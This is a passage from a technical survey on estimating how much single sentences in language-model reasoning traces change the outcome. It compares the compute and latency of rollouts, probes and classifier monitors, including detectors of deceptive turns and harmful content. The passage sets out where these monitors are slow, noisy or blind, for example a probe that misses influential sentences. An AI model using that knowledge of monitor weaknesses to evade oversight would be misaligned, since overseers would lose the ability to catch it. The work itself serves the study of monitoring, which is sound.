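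Merrill and Srivastava measured how much accuracy is lost by running fewer continuations. They ran 100 continuations at every sentence of 100 short deceptive traces from their card game, then repeated the analysis using only 10, 25 or 50 of them. The average error against the full set was 0.103, 0.058 and 0.033, respectively. Where the full set showed a jump of at least 0.3, the jump appeared within one sentence of the same position in 74%, 88% and 94% of cases.

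These errors are somewhat too low, because each smaller set is part of the reference it is compared with. A set of 50 makes up half of the full 100, and correcting for this overlap raises its error from 0.033 to about 0.047. The result still supports the choice of 50 for finding big jumps.

There is no strong reason to use the same number of rollouts everywhere. At V = 0.95, 19 rollouts give the same standard error as 100 do at V = 0.5. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025), a paper on labelling steps in mathematical solutions, identifies fixed budgets as the bottleneck in current labelling pipelines and proposes allocating rollouts adaptively.

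### Borrowing rollouts from neighbouring prefixes

Another way to save compute is to use rollouts from one prefix to help estimate the outcome distribution at the next, since most neighbouring prefixes have nearly the same distribution. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) built a statistical method on this idea in *Forking Fast* and tested how much compute it saves.

An unusually dense set of rollouts on 100 multiple-choice questions from tinyMMLU, a small version of a standard knowledge test, came to 1.77 billion tokens. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was resampled at every token, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, at every sentence. At each position, every next token with a probability of at least 0.05 got 200 continuations. For two questions, the number went up to 1,000.

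With so many samples, the curves that had looked jagged became smooth, apart from sharp changes at a few forking points. To check whether the jaggedness had been noise, the team split the rollouts at each position into separate groups and compared the groups. They measured the gap with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. (When there are only two outcomes, it is just the difference in V.)

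If the noise comes only from sampling, the counts of each answer follow a multinomial distribution, which extends coin flipping to more than two outcomes, and the gap should shrink in proportion to 1/√S for S samples. The slope on a log-log plot should then be −0.5. The measured slope was −0.49, and the size of the gap was within 2% of the prediction. So a spiky influence curve drawn from 20 or 30 rollouts per token mostly reflects sampling error.

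Their method for smoothing a cheap set of rollouts has three parts.

1. A change-point algorithm divides the trace into segments. It looks for the set of breaks that best explains the answer counts, with a penalty for each additional break so that it doesn't put one at every wobble.
2. Within each segment, every position borrows answer counts from its neighbours. Close neighbours count for more than distant ones, and no counts cross a break. This lets the estimate drift slowly inside a segment but keeps the sudden changes between segments sharp.
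3. Cross-validation sets the penalty and the width of the borrowing. With 20 rollouts per position, for example, the method fits on 16 and checks how well the result predicts the other 4, for each of five such splits.

The team expressed the benefit as a multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that smoothed estimates are as accurate as raw estimates from three times as many rollouts.

| Rollouts per position | Every token | Every fourth token | Every sentence (reasoning model) |
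|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Smoothing helps most when there are the fewest rollouts, and the benefit has almost disappeared by 100. In the middle row, which is the most relevant to sentence-level work, 30 smoothed rollouts are about as accurate as 93 raw ones. With that reduction, the *Thought Anchors* example would use about 9 million tokens instead of 30 million.

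Those multipliers average over all positions, however, and most positions lie on flat stretches where borrowing is safe. Smoothing also helped around forks with a change of at least 0.10 between neighbouring positions. At a threshold of 0.15 the advantage disappeared, and at 0.20 the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones. The main cause is probably that a break placed a few tokens off mixes answers from both sides of the fork, which adds more error the more the two sides differ. Only 21 questions had forks of 0.20 or more, so the size of the loss is uncertain. But Merrill and Srivastava define a jump as a change of more than 0.3, so jumps fall in the group where smoothing did not help.

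The segmentation step matters only near forks. Removing it and keeping just the borrowing preserved 93–96% of the overall improvement but blurred the forks. In one example, the error rose from 0.009 to 0.272. A method can therefore score very well on average while erasing the events that influence studies are meant to find.

Sampling at fewer positions has a similar weakness. For raw data on a fixed budget, wider spacing improves average accuracy because it allows more rollouts at each position, but it increases the error around forks. With 30 rollouts per position, that error rose from 0.067 when sampling every fourth token to 0.094 at every eighth and 0.159 at every sixteenth. At wider spacings it levelled off, because the analysis had already missed the fork entirely.

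Bigelow and colleagues conclude that smoothing reduces the number of rollouts needed by roughly a factor of 15 within segments, and by a factor of 4 without losing accuracy in identifying forks. Given the results at large forks, the factor of 4 looks safe only for moderate ones. The evidence is also limited to two 8-billion-parameter models on short multiple-choice problems. The method's 90% uncertainty intervals contained the reference value only 48–64% of the time on the questions used for development, so the team recommends using the estimates without the intervals. An autonomous AI agent called Silico carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.

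### Searching for the jump

If the aim is to find one large jump, most prefixes need no rollouts. Researchers who train models to grade reasoning steps have used this idea since at least 2024. According to *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025), such training needs only the first wrong step of a failed solution, because every step before it counts as correct and every step after it as incorrect. A binary search can find that step by testing the middle of the solution, discarding one half, and repeating. In an example from *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), three rounds of rollouts are enough to locate an error at the seventh step. The method in that paper also stores the rollouts and starts later searches from them, so fewer are wasted.

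Merrill and Srivastava adapted the search to deception. They start with a trace that ended deceptively and look for the earliest prefix from which more than half of the continuations are deceptive. In a 64-sentence trace, the search might go like this (the rates are invented).

| Sentence tested | Deception rate from there | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.10 | later |
| 48 | 0.85 | earlier |
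| 40 | 0.15 | later |
| 44 | 0.80 | earlier |
| 42 | 0.75 | earlier |
| 41 | 0.20 | stop: the rate crosses 0.5 at sentence 42 |

The search so far has tested six prefixes instead of 64. But the rate doesn't always change most where it crosses one half. For example, it might jump from 0.05 to 0.45 at one sentence, then rise gradually and pass 0.5 ten sentences later. The procedure therefore runs eight rounds of refinement. Each round finds the two neighbouring tested prefixes with the largest rise in the rate between them, then tests a prefix midway between the two.

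On average this took between 14 and 15 prefixes per trace, whereas the traces had 43 to 70 sentences depending on the model, so three to five times fewer prefixes were needed than if every sentence had been tested. The reduction grows with length, because doubling the trace adds only one step to the binary search. The 144-sentence trace would need about 16 prefixes, or about 1.7 million tokens with 50 rollouts at each.

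The search can miss changes because it assumes that the rate starts low, ends high and mostly rises in between. If the rate climbs at sentence 10 and falls back at sentence 14, a search that tests only sentences 8 and 16 misses both changes. If a trace has several turning points, the search may find only one of them. The search also needs the finished trace because it starts at the middle, whereas a live method must examine sentences as they are generated.

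Even with this reduction, localising jumps in 100,000 traces took 91.5 billion generated tokens, or about 915,000 per trace. The work took around six weeks on 24 GPUs, or nearly 15 minutes of one GPU's time per trace, and produced 2.2 terabytes of data. At the same rate of about 1,000 tokens per second per GPU, full resampling of the *Thought Anchors* trace would take one GPU eight hours.

### Cheaper methods, and how long each takes

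A live detector is limited by time as well as compute, because its score has to arrive in time to be used. Rollouts from one prefix can run in parallel, so with enough hardware a hundred take no longer than one. But each rollout still has to reach the end of the output, so if the model keeps writing in the meantime, the rollouts finish at about the same time as the output, too late to change it.

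The alternative is to pause for rollouts after every sentence. At an assumed but plausible speed of 50 tokens per second, the model would finish the 4,208-token trace in 84 seconds without pauses. With a pause at each of the 144 sentences, it would take about 1 hour and 40 minutes, however many GPUs were available.

Forcing an immediate answer avoids the long continuations. Scalena and colleagues need up to n + 1 forward passes for a trace of n sentences, and still consider this too much computation for practical use on new traces. That judgement depends on whether the system reuses its computation for the prefix. If it has to reprocess the prefix for every test, it processes about 300,000 tokens for the example trace. With reuse, each test adds only the short prompt for an answer and the answer itself.

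Forced answers save compute, but they measure how much of the solution the model has already written, which is a different quantity from the one rollouts measure. Scalena and colleagues add a further limitation of their version, which always takes the most probable answer. It may miss a sentence that shifts a good deal of probability between answers without changing which one is most probable.

**A separate text classifier** is another language model that reads the output and scores it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calculates its cost as the number of tokens it reads times the price per token read, plus the number it writes times the price per token written. A classifier that scores each message separately reads every token once. If it instead rereads everything so far at each decision, the number of tokens it reads grows with the square of the number of messages.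 For the example trace, the first approach reads 4,208 tokens and the second about 305,000. A classifier that writes out its reasoning before each verdict writes 10 to 100 times as many tokens.

A probe needs even less computation because the generating model has already computed the activations. The simplest kind just multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared probes on Qwen2.5-32B with Qwen3Guard, a 4-billion-parameter text classifier. Qwen3Guard used about 760,000 times as many additional arithmetic operations as a probe that combines its scores over a moving window.

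The 32B model has 5,120 activations per token at each layer, so a linear probe needs about 10,000 operations per token, while a 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe saves compute only if it uses activations the 32B model produces as it generates the text. Replaying the text through that model to obtain them would take about eight times as much compute as running the classifier.

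*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives a lower ratio of over 10,000, which still makes the probe's computation nearly negligible. The effect on a working system also seems small. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 very small activation classifiers at once inside vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and kept 97–98% of normal throughput. Throughput is total output per second, so it doesn't directly measure the delay for one user, but a large delay at every token would have lowered it.

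The table compares the methods for the 144-sentence trace. All entries are estimates from the formulas above, assuming a generating model with 14 billion parameters, a classifier with 4 billion, forced answers of ten tokens, and enough hardware to run all rollouts from a prefix in parallel.

| Method | Tokens for one trace | Compute, relative to writing the trace once | When a score arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
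| Full resampling, 100 rollouts per sentence | 30 million written | 7,200 | 42 seconds after a sentence halfway through |
| Smoothed resampling, 30 rollouts per sentence | 9 million written | 2,200 | after the trace ends |
| Binary search with refinement, 50 rollouts per prefix | 1.7 million written | 400 | about 11 minutes after the trace ends |
| Forced answer, one per sentence, prefix kept in memory | 1,450 written | 0.3 | 0.2 seconds after the sentence |
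| Text classifier, rereading the prefix at every sentence | 305,000 read | 21 | after one pass over the prefix |
| Text classifier, reading each token once | 4,208 read | 0.3 | after one pass over the new sentence |
| Probe on existing activations | none | less than 0.000001 | almost immediately |

Unlike the other methods, binary search saves compute but adds waiting time. Each of its about 16 rounds depends on the result of the previous one, so they can't run in parallel.

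A detector that runs quickly doesn't necessarily raise an alarm early. In Guan and colleagues' comparison of harmful-content detectors, Qwen3Guard typically raised its first alarm 3% of the way through a response it caught, and the moving-window probe 14% of the way through. But the probe raised false alarms on 1.7% of safe responses, compared with 5.8% for Qwen3Guard. A detector of influence could differ in timing and accuracy. The compute measurements are more likely to carry over, since compute depends on the detector's size and how much it reads, not on what it has learned to detect.

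Systems can also use a method that takes little compute to decide where to run one that takes more. For the Gemini probes, passing the uncertain 8% of cases to a language model brought the error below that of either method alone, though with wide error bars. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), such combinations typically performed as well as a strong language-model monitor with a half to a third of the compute. The same approach could work for measuring influence. If a probe picked out five of the 144 sentences and rollouts then tested only those, with 100 on each side, the total would drop from 30 million tokens to about 2 million. This would miss any influential sentence that the probe did not flag.

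### When a probe repays its training labels

According to the abstract of *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, probes that predict a sentence's importance from activations reduce inference cost "by many orders of magnitude" compared with resampling. Inference cost doesn't include the rollouts needed to label the probes' training data.

The probe repays this investment after

N = (tokens spent on labels) / (tokens saved per monitored output)

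outputs. Since the probe itself costs almost nothing, the saving per output is practically the whole cost of the method it replaces. If that method is the same one that produced the labels, N is just the number of labelled traces. A probe trained on 1,000 traces breaks even at the 1,000th output.

Other comparisons give very different results. The next table expresses all compute in tokens of a 14-billion-parameter model. One column is for a probe trained on 1,000 traces like the example, which took a total of 1.7 billion tokens to label by binary search. The other is for a probe whose total includes the compute for the entire deception corpus.

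| Method the probe replaces | Cost per output, in tokens | Outputs to break even, 1,000 traces | Outputs to break even, deception corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full resampling | 30 million | 56 | 3,000 |
| Binary search with refinement | 1.7 million | 1,000 | 54,000 |
| Text classifier, rereading the prefix | 87,000 | 19,000 | 1 million |
| Text classifier, reading once | 1,200 | 1.4 million | 76 million |

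Compared with running full rollouts on every output, a probe quickly saves more compute than was needed to label its training data. But hardly anyone would run full rollouts on every output of a deployed model, so the lower two rows are a more realistic comparison for a monitoring system. They assume a classifier that works without special training. If the classifier also has to learn influence from rollout labels, both detectors need the same labels, and the probe uses less compute from the first output.

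Labelling a trace with forced answers takes 1,450 tokens, so labelling 1,000 traces takes less than 5% of the tokens needed to fully resample a single one. Scalena and colleagues trained their probe on such labels, and they caution that the probe is prone to inherit the biases of the forced-answer method.

All of these figures hold only if the labels stay valid. Continuation values and the activations a probe uses are specific to one model. When a developer updates the model, the old probe may still work to some extent, but checking this takes new rollouts, and retraining takes more. A probe that needs a million outputs to break even is worth training for a service that handles that many in a day, but not for a research model that its developers replace every month.

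## What can be known before the rest of the output exists?

Some influence scores depend on text that the model has not yet sampled, and no live detector, however well trained, can reliably predict such a score from the prefix. The definition of influence therefore limits what a live detector can achieve.

### Which definitions need later text

In the five-sentence example, sentence 3 raises V from 0.38 to 0.86. Both numbers describe possible continuations, but the prefix, the model and the sampling settings determine how probable each continuation is before anyone knows which one the model will produce. V therefore already has a definite value when sentence 3 ends, and rollouts are a slow way to estimate it. A perfect online detector could report the change of +0.48 immediately.

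At that moment, it is still unknown whether sentence 3 is the *most* influential sentence in the trace. The model might drop the subtraction at sentence 4 and lower V from 0.86 to 0.06, which would be a larger change.

| Question about a sentence | What settles the answer |
|---|---|
| How much did it change V? | the prefix, including the sentence |
| Is it the first jump of more than 0.3? | the prefix, including the sentence |
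| Is it the first logical error? | the prefix, including the sentence |
| Did it cause the largest change in the trace? | V at every later prefix |
| Was success still within reach for the last time just before it? | V at every later prefix |
| Would the answer survive if someone deleted it from the finished trace? | the wording of the later sentences |

Counterfactual importance belongs in the upper half of the table because all its rollouts start just before or just after the sentence. Receiver-head scores belong in the lower half. The settling point that Scalena and colleagues look for also belongs there, because an answer has settled only if it doesn't change later.

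Small differences in wording can move a definition from one half to the other. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on agents that operate websites, counts a run as recoverable if some sequence of actions could still complete the task within the remaining steps. Once no such sequence exists, none can appear later, so whether a step is the first fatal one is settled when the agent takes it. Checking this would require knowing the website's underlying state and searching through all possible actions. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) similarly labels whole prefixes as logically correct or erroneous and treats every extension of an erroneous prefix as erroneous. Continuation value, by contrast, measures how often this particular model succeeds, so it can fall to 0.05 and rise again if the model happens to correct its mistake.

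### Why the next change in V averages zero

Every continuation of a prefix begins with some next token. Sorting the continuations by that token gives the recursion in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026):

V(prefix) = Σ_a p(a | prefix) · V(prefix + a)

Here p(a | prefix) is the probability that the model samples token a next. If the model stops instead, the last value is 1 or 0, depending on the outcome. So V is the weighted average of its possible values one token later, and its expected change is zero. Repeating this step token by token extends the result to whole sentences. A quantity with this property is called a martingale, and a common example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game.

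At the fork after sentence 2, where V has a 40% chance of rising to 0.86 and a 60% chance of falling to 0.06, the expected change is

0.4 × (+0.48) + 0.6 × (−0.32) = 0.

A detector with perfect knowledge of the prefix could report the size of the coming fork (the root-mean-square change is 0.39) and that a fall is more likely than a rise. It could not predict which branch the model will take.

This rule doesn't apply to forced answers. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) compares the probability that an answer given now would be correct with V, the probability that the final answer will be correct. V has no predictable drift, but forced-answer accuracy can drift, and the gap between the two equals the drift still to come. In the example, forced answers were correct 30% of the time after sentence 3, when V was 0.86, so their accuracy should rise by another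 0.56 on average before the end. A detector could predict much of that rise because nearly every continuation calculates the overlap next.

Zhou and colleagues also separated the two quantities experimentally. At 90 points where a small reasoning model already had a correct answer, they inserted a sentence claiming that the answer was wrong and suggesting an incorrect one. The model was correct only 32% of the time when forced to answer immediately afterwards, but 94% of the time when it continued reasoning, about the same as without the insertion. A detector trained on forced answers would therefore rate the inserted sentence as very influential, while one trained on V would rate it as having almost no influence.

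### How much influence a trace has room for

The martingale property also limits the size of the changes. Write V₀ for the value at the bare question and V_T for the value once the outcome is known, which is 0 or 1. Each change averages zero whatever came before it, so the products of different changes cancel on average, leaving only the squares:

E[ Σ (V_{t+1} − V_t)² ] = E[V_T²] − V₀² = V₀ − V₀² = V₀(1 − V₀)

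The second step works because V_T² = V_T when V_T is 0 or 1, and because the mean of V_T is V₀. *BRIAR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for reasoning traces and notes that the total cannot exceed 1/4.

With V₀ = 0.40, the expected total in the example is 0.24. The five squared changes in the table add up to 0.249, including 0.230 from sentence 3. The total for a single trace can be above or below 0.24, but the average over all traces from that question is 0.24.

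The formula doesn't depend on length. If 144 sentences shared the maximum of 1/4 equally, each would change V by only about 0.04. *Remember What Changes the Odds* (2026), a paper on memory for robots, uses the same identity to show that the expected number of changes of size δ or more is at most 1/(4δ²). For δ = 0.3, that is 2.8 per trace, however long the trace is. If the outcome is a deceptive answer with a 5% chance at the start, the limit drops to about 0.5. Influential sentences are therefore rare partly because of this mathematical limit, which applies to any model that samples its text.

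The identity also applies from any later point. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026) shows that the expected sum of squared changes still to come is V(1 − V) at the current prefix. This is 0.236 after sentence 2, of which the coming fork accounts for 0.154, and 0.12 after sentence 3. At V = 0.99 it is below 0.01, so the expected number of further jumps of 0.3 is at most 0.11. A detector that tracks V accurately can therefore also estimate how much influence remains as the output is generated.

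*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), a study of how people revise their beliefs, tests whether beliefs move by the right amount, and anyone building a detector can use the same test. For a correct forecaster who forgets nothing, the average sum of squared movements must equal the average reduction in uncertainty. Suppose a probe's estimate of V starts at 0.40 and moves up or down by 0.1 at each of 144 sentences. Its squared movements add up to 1.44, six times the average for a correct forecast, so most of the movement can't be influence. The test needs many ordinary traces but no rollouts.

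### Traces chosen for how they ended

These results hold for ordinary samples from the model. Much of the research on influence instead uses traces selected by their outcome. For example, Merrill and Srivastava select deceptive traces, and Subhnil and colleagues select incorrect ones. V does drift along traces selected this way.

*TPPO* (2026) gives a formula that shows why. The model's next-token probabilities are a weighted average of those for continuations that will succeed (weight V) and those for continuations that will fail (weight 1 − V). Keeping only the failures discards the probabilities for successful continuations. After sentence 2, 5.6% of all continuations mention the overlap and fail, while 56.4% skip it and fail, so the overlap comes up in only 9% of the failures, compared with 40% of all continuations. The expected change at sentence 3 is −0.25 among traces that end wrong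 and +0.40 among traces that end right. These cancel when weighted by 0.62 and 0.38.

So V falls on average along failed traces even if the model reasons as it always does. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) took one wrong response per question from each of several models, cut it at nine points between 10% and 90% of its length, and measured how rollout accuracy declined as the prefix grew. Selection alone would produce some decline in every model, so the differences between models are more informative than the decline itself.

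Selecting points by how their traces ended can badly distort an estimate. Zhou and colleagues found 379 points at which their model held a correct answer, without looking at how the traces ended. Fresh continuations from these points lost the answer 3.6% of the time on average, but those from the 12 points whose original traces had ended wrong lost it 52% of the time. Someone who studied only failed traces would have concluded that further reasoning ruins a correct answer about half the time.

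Fresh rollouts from a prefix in a failed trace still give an unbiased estimate of V at that prefix, because they do not depend on how the original trace continued. However, using only failed traces changes which prefixes appear in the data. A detector trained this way can learn the correct value for each prefix and still misestimate how often harmful jumps occur, which affects the alarm threshold its developers choose.

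The rollouts also have to follow the same sampling rules as the trace. Subhnil and colleagues capped each rollout at 4,096 tokens, although the original traces could run to about 16,000. If a continuation from an early prefix needs more tokens than the cap allows, it may count as a failure. The estimated V would then tend to rise along the trace because later prefixes leave less text to generate, regardless of the reasoning.

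### What a probe learns from final labels

V is a legitimate target for a live detector, but labelling it with rollouts takes a lot of compute. Many developers instead use final labels, marking every step of a correct trace 1 and every step of an incorrect trace 0, including the sound steps before the mistake. This looks like a poor way to teach a probe about individual steps.

Proposition 1 in the paper by Subhnil and colleagues explains why it can work. Let h stand for the activations that the probe reads up to a given step, and Y for the final label. Suppose that the training loss is strictly proper, which means that stating the true probability gives the lowest expected loss. Log loss and squared error both qualify. With unlimited data and no restriction on the function, the best possible probe is

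g*(h) = E[Y | h] = E[V | h].

Of 100 traces that all pass through the prefix ending with sentence 2, about 38 would carry the label 1 and 62 the label 0. The single number that minimises the loss across them is the average of their labels, 0.38. Long traces contribute more steps to the training data, which affects how often a kind of prefix appears but not the best output for any particular prefix.

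A probe trained on final labels can therefore estimate the same quantity as rollouts. Process reward models, which grade each step of a solution, can also be trained to estimate it. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats their score, which is computed without any later steps, as the probability that the prefix leads to a correct answer.

The second equality in the formula contains a condition that is easy to miss. The probe estimates the average of V over all prefixes that produce the same h, which equals V itself only if h retains everything in the prefix that helps predict the outcome. Suppose the remark about the overlap produces the same h in two equally common prefixes, one with V = 0.86 and the other, where the model tends to mishandle the subtraction, with V = 0.30. The probe's best estimate for both is 0.58, so the estimated change at sentence 3 would be +0.20 instead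 of +0.48.

Good calibration wouldn't reveal the problem, because 58% of the traces scored 0.58 do end correctly. Subhnil and colleagues did not test the condition. They point out that activations from one token position at two layers may discard relevant information.

### What no function of the prefix can return

Their second proposition concerns the best reachable value V*, which is the highest V at the current step or any later one. They define the failing step of an incorrect trace as the first step where V* is 0.1 or less.

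According to Proposition 2, a function of the prefix can equal V* exactly if and only if

Var(V* | prefix) = 0,

where the variance is over the ways an incorrect trace could continue from that prefix. Similarly, a function of the prefix can name the failing step if and only if the prefix leaves only one possibility for it. Since the activations follow deterministically from the prefix, a probe that reads them has no additional information. Better labels or a different loss wouldn't help.

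The proof splits the squared error of any predictor f into two parts:

E[(V* − f)²] = E[Var(V* | prefix)] + E[(E[V* | prefix] − f)²]

Training can reduce the second part to zero by making f the conditional average. The first part remains.

After sentence 2 of the example, 9% of the failures pass through V = 0.86 before going wrong, so their V* is at least 0.86. If the other 91% never recover, their V* is 0.38. If we also take 0.86 as the peak for the first group, the best prediction of V* is 0.42, which is right on average but wrong for every individual trace. The typical error is 0.14.

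How much this matters in practice is unknown. Subhnil and colleagues state that they did not measure the variance, and that Proposition 2 therefore doesn't explain why their probes had trouble finding the failing step. The variance can also be zero when the outcome is uncertain. In their counterexample, V stays at the same level through all the remaining reasoning and changes only when the model samples the final answer, so V* is already known while the outcome is still open.

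Suppose the model has taken the wrong branch and V is 0.06. This is the failing step only if V never rises above 0.1 again. Let c be the chance that it does rise above 0.1. Those continuations would then succeed at least 10% of the time, so 0.10c can't exceed 0.06, and c is at most 0.6. It could also be zero, as in the counterexample. An alarm at this point could therefore be premature in anywhere from none to 60% of cases, and V alone doesn't determine where in that range the true figure lies.

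The same reasoning can also give a fairly confident early answer to a question normally answered in hindsight, which is whether any later sentence will match the change of 0.48. After sentence 3, the chance of failure is 0.14. A later sentence could match that change only if V were 0.52 or lower at some point, which means a chance of failure of at least 0.48. The probability of that is at most 0.14/0.48, or 29%. A detector with accurate values could therefore report, with at least 71% confidence, that no later sentence will do so.

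Hindsight labels can be used to train a detector, provided that people read its output as a probability. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a warning system for agents, labels each prefix by whether the run failed within a set number of further steps. The label comes from the finished run, but the detector receives only the prefix and estimates the probability of failure within that number of steps. With no step limit, that probability is 1 − V.

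### How long evidence takes to accumulate

Even when the prefix determines a score, the score may be hard to estimate from a single sentence. If each sentence provides weak evidence, a detector has to combine several before it can raise an alarm without too many mistakes. Sequential change detection, a branch of statistics, studies how long that takes.

In the standard problem, observations follow a distribution p₀ until some unknown time and p₁ afterwards. Page's CUSUM rule from 1954 keeps a running score:

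S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log[ p₁(x_t) / p₀(x_t) ])

The logarithm is positive when observation x_t fits the changed state better than the normal one. Before the change, it is negative on average, so a floor of zero keeps the score S_t from falling too low to rise quickly after the change. The alarm sounds when S_t reaches a threshold. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection.

In 1971, Lorden proved a limit on this trade-off. If γ is the average number of observations between false alarms when nothing has changed, then for large γ

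delay ≥ about ln γ / D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p₁ from p₀, the average evidence per observation after the change. Its unit is the nat. *Bandwidth and Energy Efficient Decentralized Sequential Change Detection* (2012) describes Lorden's measure of delay as a worst case over both the time of the change and the observations before it. CUSUM achieves the smallest possible delay on that measure.

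Suppose a monitor tolerates one false alarm per 10,000 sentences, or about one in every 69 traces of 144 sentences. Suppose also that each sentence after the change supplies 0.5 nats, which is what a detector gets if its score has a bell-shaped distribution and the change shifts the average by one standard deviation. The delay is then

ln(10,000) / 0.5 = 9.21 / 0.5 ≈ 18 sentences.

Better signals shorten the detection delay far more than a looser limit on false alarms does. Halving the evidence per sentence doubles the delay to 37 sentences, while making false alarms ten times rarer adds fewer than five.

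Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied the theory to generated text to find the token where a model starts to make things up. The features carried an estimated 3.5 nats of information per token. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay is 1.3 tokens. The fastest detector caught only 24% of cases and took 11.5 tokens to catch those. Itkin attributes most of the gap in delay to the detector's score, which captured only 0.78 of the 3.5 nats. The theoretical limit was therefore a poor guide to the trained detector's performance, even though the theory suits this task better than it suits detecting influence.

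Model traces depart from the theory in several ways. Neighbouring sentences share content, so their evidence overlaps and the true delay is likely to be longer than the formula gives. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, credits Lai with extending the limit to dependent observations in 1998. That extension requires the average evidence per observation to settle to a constant (*Sequential change-point detection*, 2022), which it has little chance to do in a trace of 144 sentences on a shifting subject. The limit also applies to a fixed pair of distributions with a finite divergence (*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, 2026), whereas a turn towards an error in algebra probably looks quite different from a turn towards deception. Traces can also contain several jumps in opposite directions. Finally, traces end,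 so an alarm that needs 18 sentences cannot catch a change that occurs 10 sentences before the end.

The most important difference is that the theory assumes a lasting change, so that every later observation adds evidence. A hallucinated passage roughly fits that assumption because it continues for a while, but an influential sentence may not. If the activations continue to reflect the new value of V, a detector can accumulate evidence as CUSUM does. If only the sentence itself looks unusual, later sentences add no evidence, and the detector has to recognise it immediately or miss it. But that one sentence might supply far more than 0.5 nats, and then the estimate of 18 sentences would be much too pessimistic.

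## How should a live detector be tested against rollouts?

The usual test compares a detector's scores with the results of rollouts. Researchers use a model to generate traces for a set of problems, sample rollouts from many prefixes of those traces, and turn the results into labels. They train the detector on traces from some of the problems, then run it on traces from the others, giving it only the prefix at each point, and check its scores against the labels.

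Subhnil and colleagues tested probes against rollouts on a large scale. Two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each wrote 144,000 traces for 35,854 hard mathematics problems. The researchers divided the traces into steps of at least 400 tokens and sampled 8 rollouts, or sometimes 16, at about every second step of each incorrect trace. They decided in advance to count a probe as a success only if it beat methods that use no activations by 0.05 in AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

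Precautions like this matter because a detector can score well on such a test without detecting influence. Noisy labels can also make a good detector score badly.

### Noise in the labels

Rollout labels contain sampling error, so even a perfect detector would disagree with some of them. As in the comparisons between attribution methods, the highest correlation that can be expected between a detector's scores and the labels is the square root of the labels' reliability, which is the share of their variance that is not noise.

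This ceiling depends heavily on what the detector predicts. Suppose it predicts V, and the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their variance is then 1/12, and K rollouts add an average error variance of 1/(6K), which is small in comparison even at K = 8.

Changes in V are much smaller than the values themselves. If 3% of the sentences in 144-sentence traces change V by 0.2 and the rest by 0.02, the true changes have a variance of only 0.0016, even though they already account for most of the limit of 1/4 on the expected sum of squared changes. Near V = 0.5, the sampling error in a measured change has a variance of 0.0625 with 8 rollouts on each side of a sentence and 0.005 with 100.

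| Quantity the detector predicts | Highest correlation, 8 rollouts | Highest correlation, 100 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| V at a prefix | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Change in V at a sentence | 0.16 | 0.49 |

With 8 rollouts, a correlation of 0.15 would therefore be close to perfect for a detector of influence but very poor for a detector of V. If a study reports only the correlation, readers cannot judge how good that result is.

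Yes-or-no labels made from these measurements have the same problem. At V = 0.5, a sentence with no effect will still show a measured change of 0.2 or more about 45% of the time with 8 rollouts on each side, compared with 0.6% of the time with 100. Most of the sentences labeled "influential" in the 8-rollout data would be ordinary ones that happened to get uneven samples.

In the Qwen3 study, Subhnil and colleagues report an agreement of 0.638 between labels based on 8 rollouts and reference labels based on more, rising to 0.754 with 16 rollouts. They give no margin of error for either figure. Of 815 traces classed as failing at a particular step based on one set of rollouts, 84 fell into a different category based on another set.

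Their estimates also have a small systematic error, because one rollout in each batch always took the most probable next token while the others sampled at random. If V is 0.3 and that one rollout fails, the expected estimate is 0.26 with 8 rollouts and 0.28 with 16, so prefixes with different numbers of rollouts aren't quite comparable.

Noisy labels do less harm in training than in testing, provided the labels are success rates rather than yes-or-no judgements. In training, random errors tend to cancel because the detector learns an average over similar prefixes, but in testing they lower every detector's score. If the total number of rollouts is fixed, it is therefore better to run a few for each training prefix and many for each test prefix.

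### When influential sentences are rare

Suppose that a detector catches 80% of influential sentences and correctly ignores 80% of the others. If half of the test sentences are influential, 80% of its alarms are right. In ordinary output, where perhaps 3% of sentences are influential, the result for 1,000 sentences looks very different:

- 30 influential sentences × 0.80 = 24 correct alarms
- 970 other sentences × 0.20 = 194 false alarms
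- 24 / (24 + 194) = 11% of alarms correct

In a trace of 144 sentences, this detector would raise about 28 false alarms and three or four correct ones.

Raising the alarm threshold has limited benefit. If the scores for influential and ordinary sentences follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of 0.88, which many papers would present as a strong result. Raising the threshold until only 2.5% of ordinary sentences trigger an alarm would cut the share of influential sentences it catches to 39%, and two thirds of its alarms would still be false.

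AUROC doesn't measure the share of a detector's alarms that would be correct in use, because it doesn't depend on how common influential sentences are. Accuracy on balanced data has the same weakness. For example, *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* tests its probes on equal numbers of important and removable steps, so its accuracies of about 80% can't be read as the share of correct alarms. A study can train on balanced data, but it should also report how many alarms are correct on complete, unselected traces.

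### Other reasons for a good score

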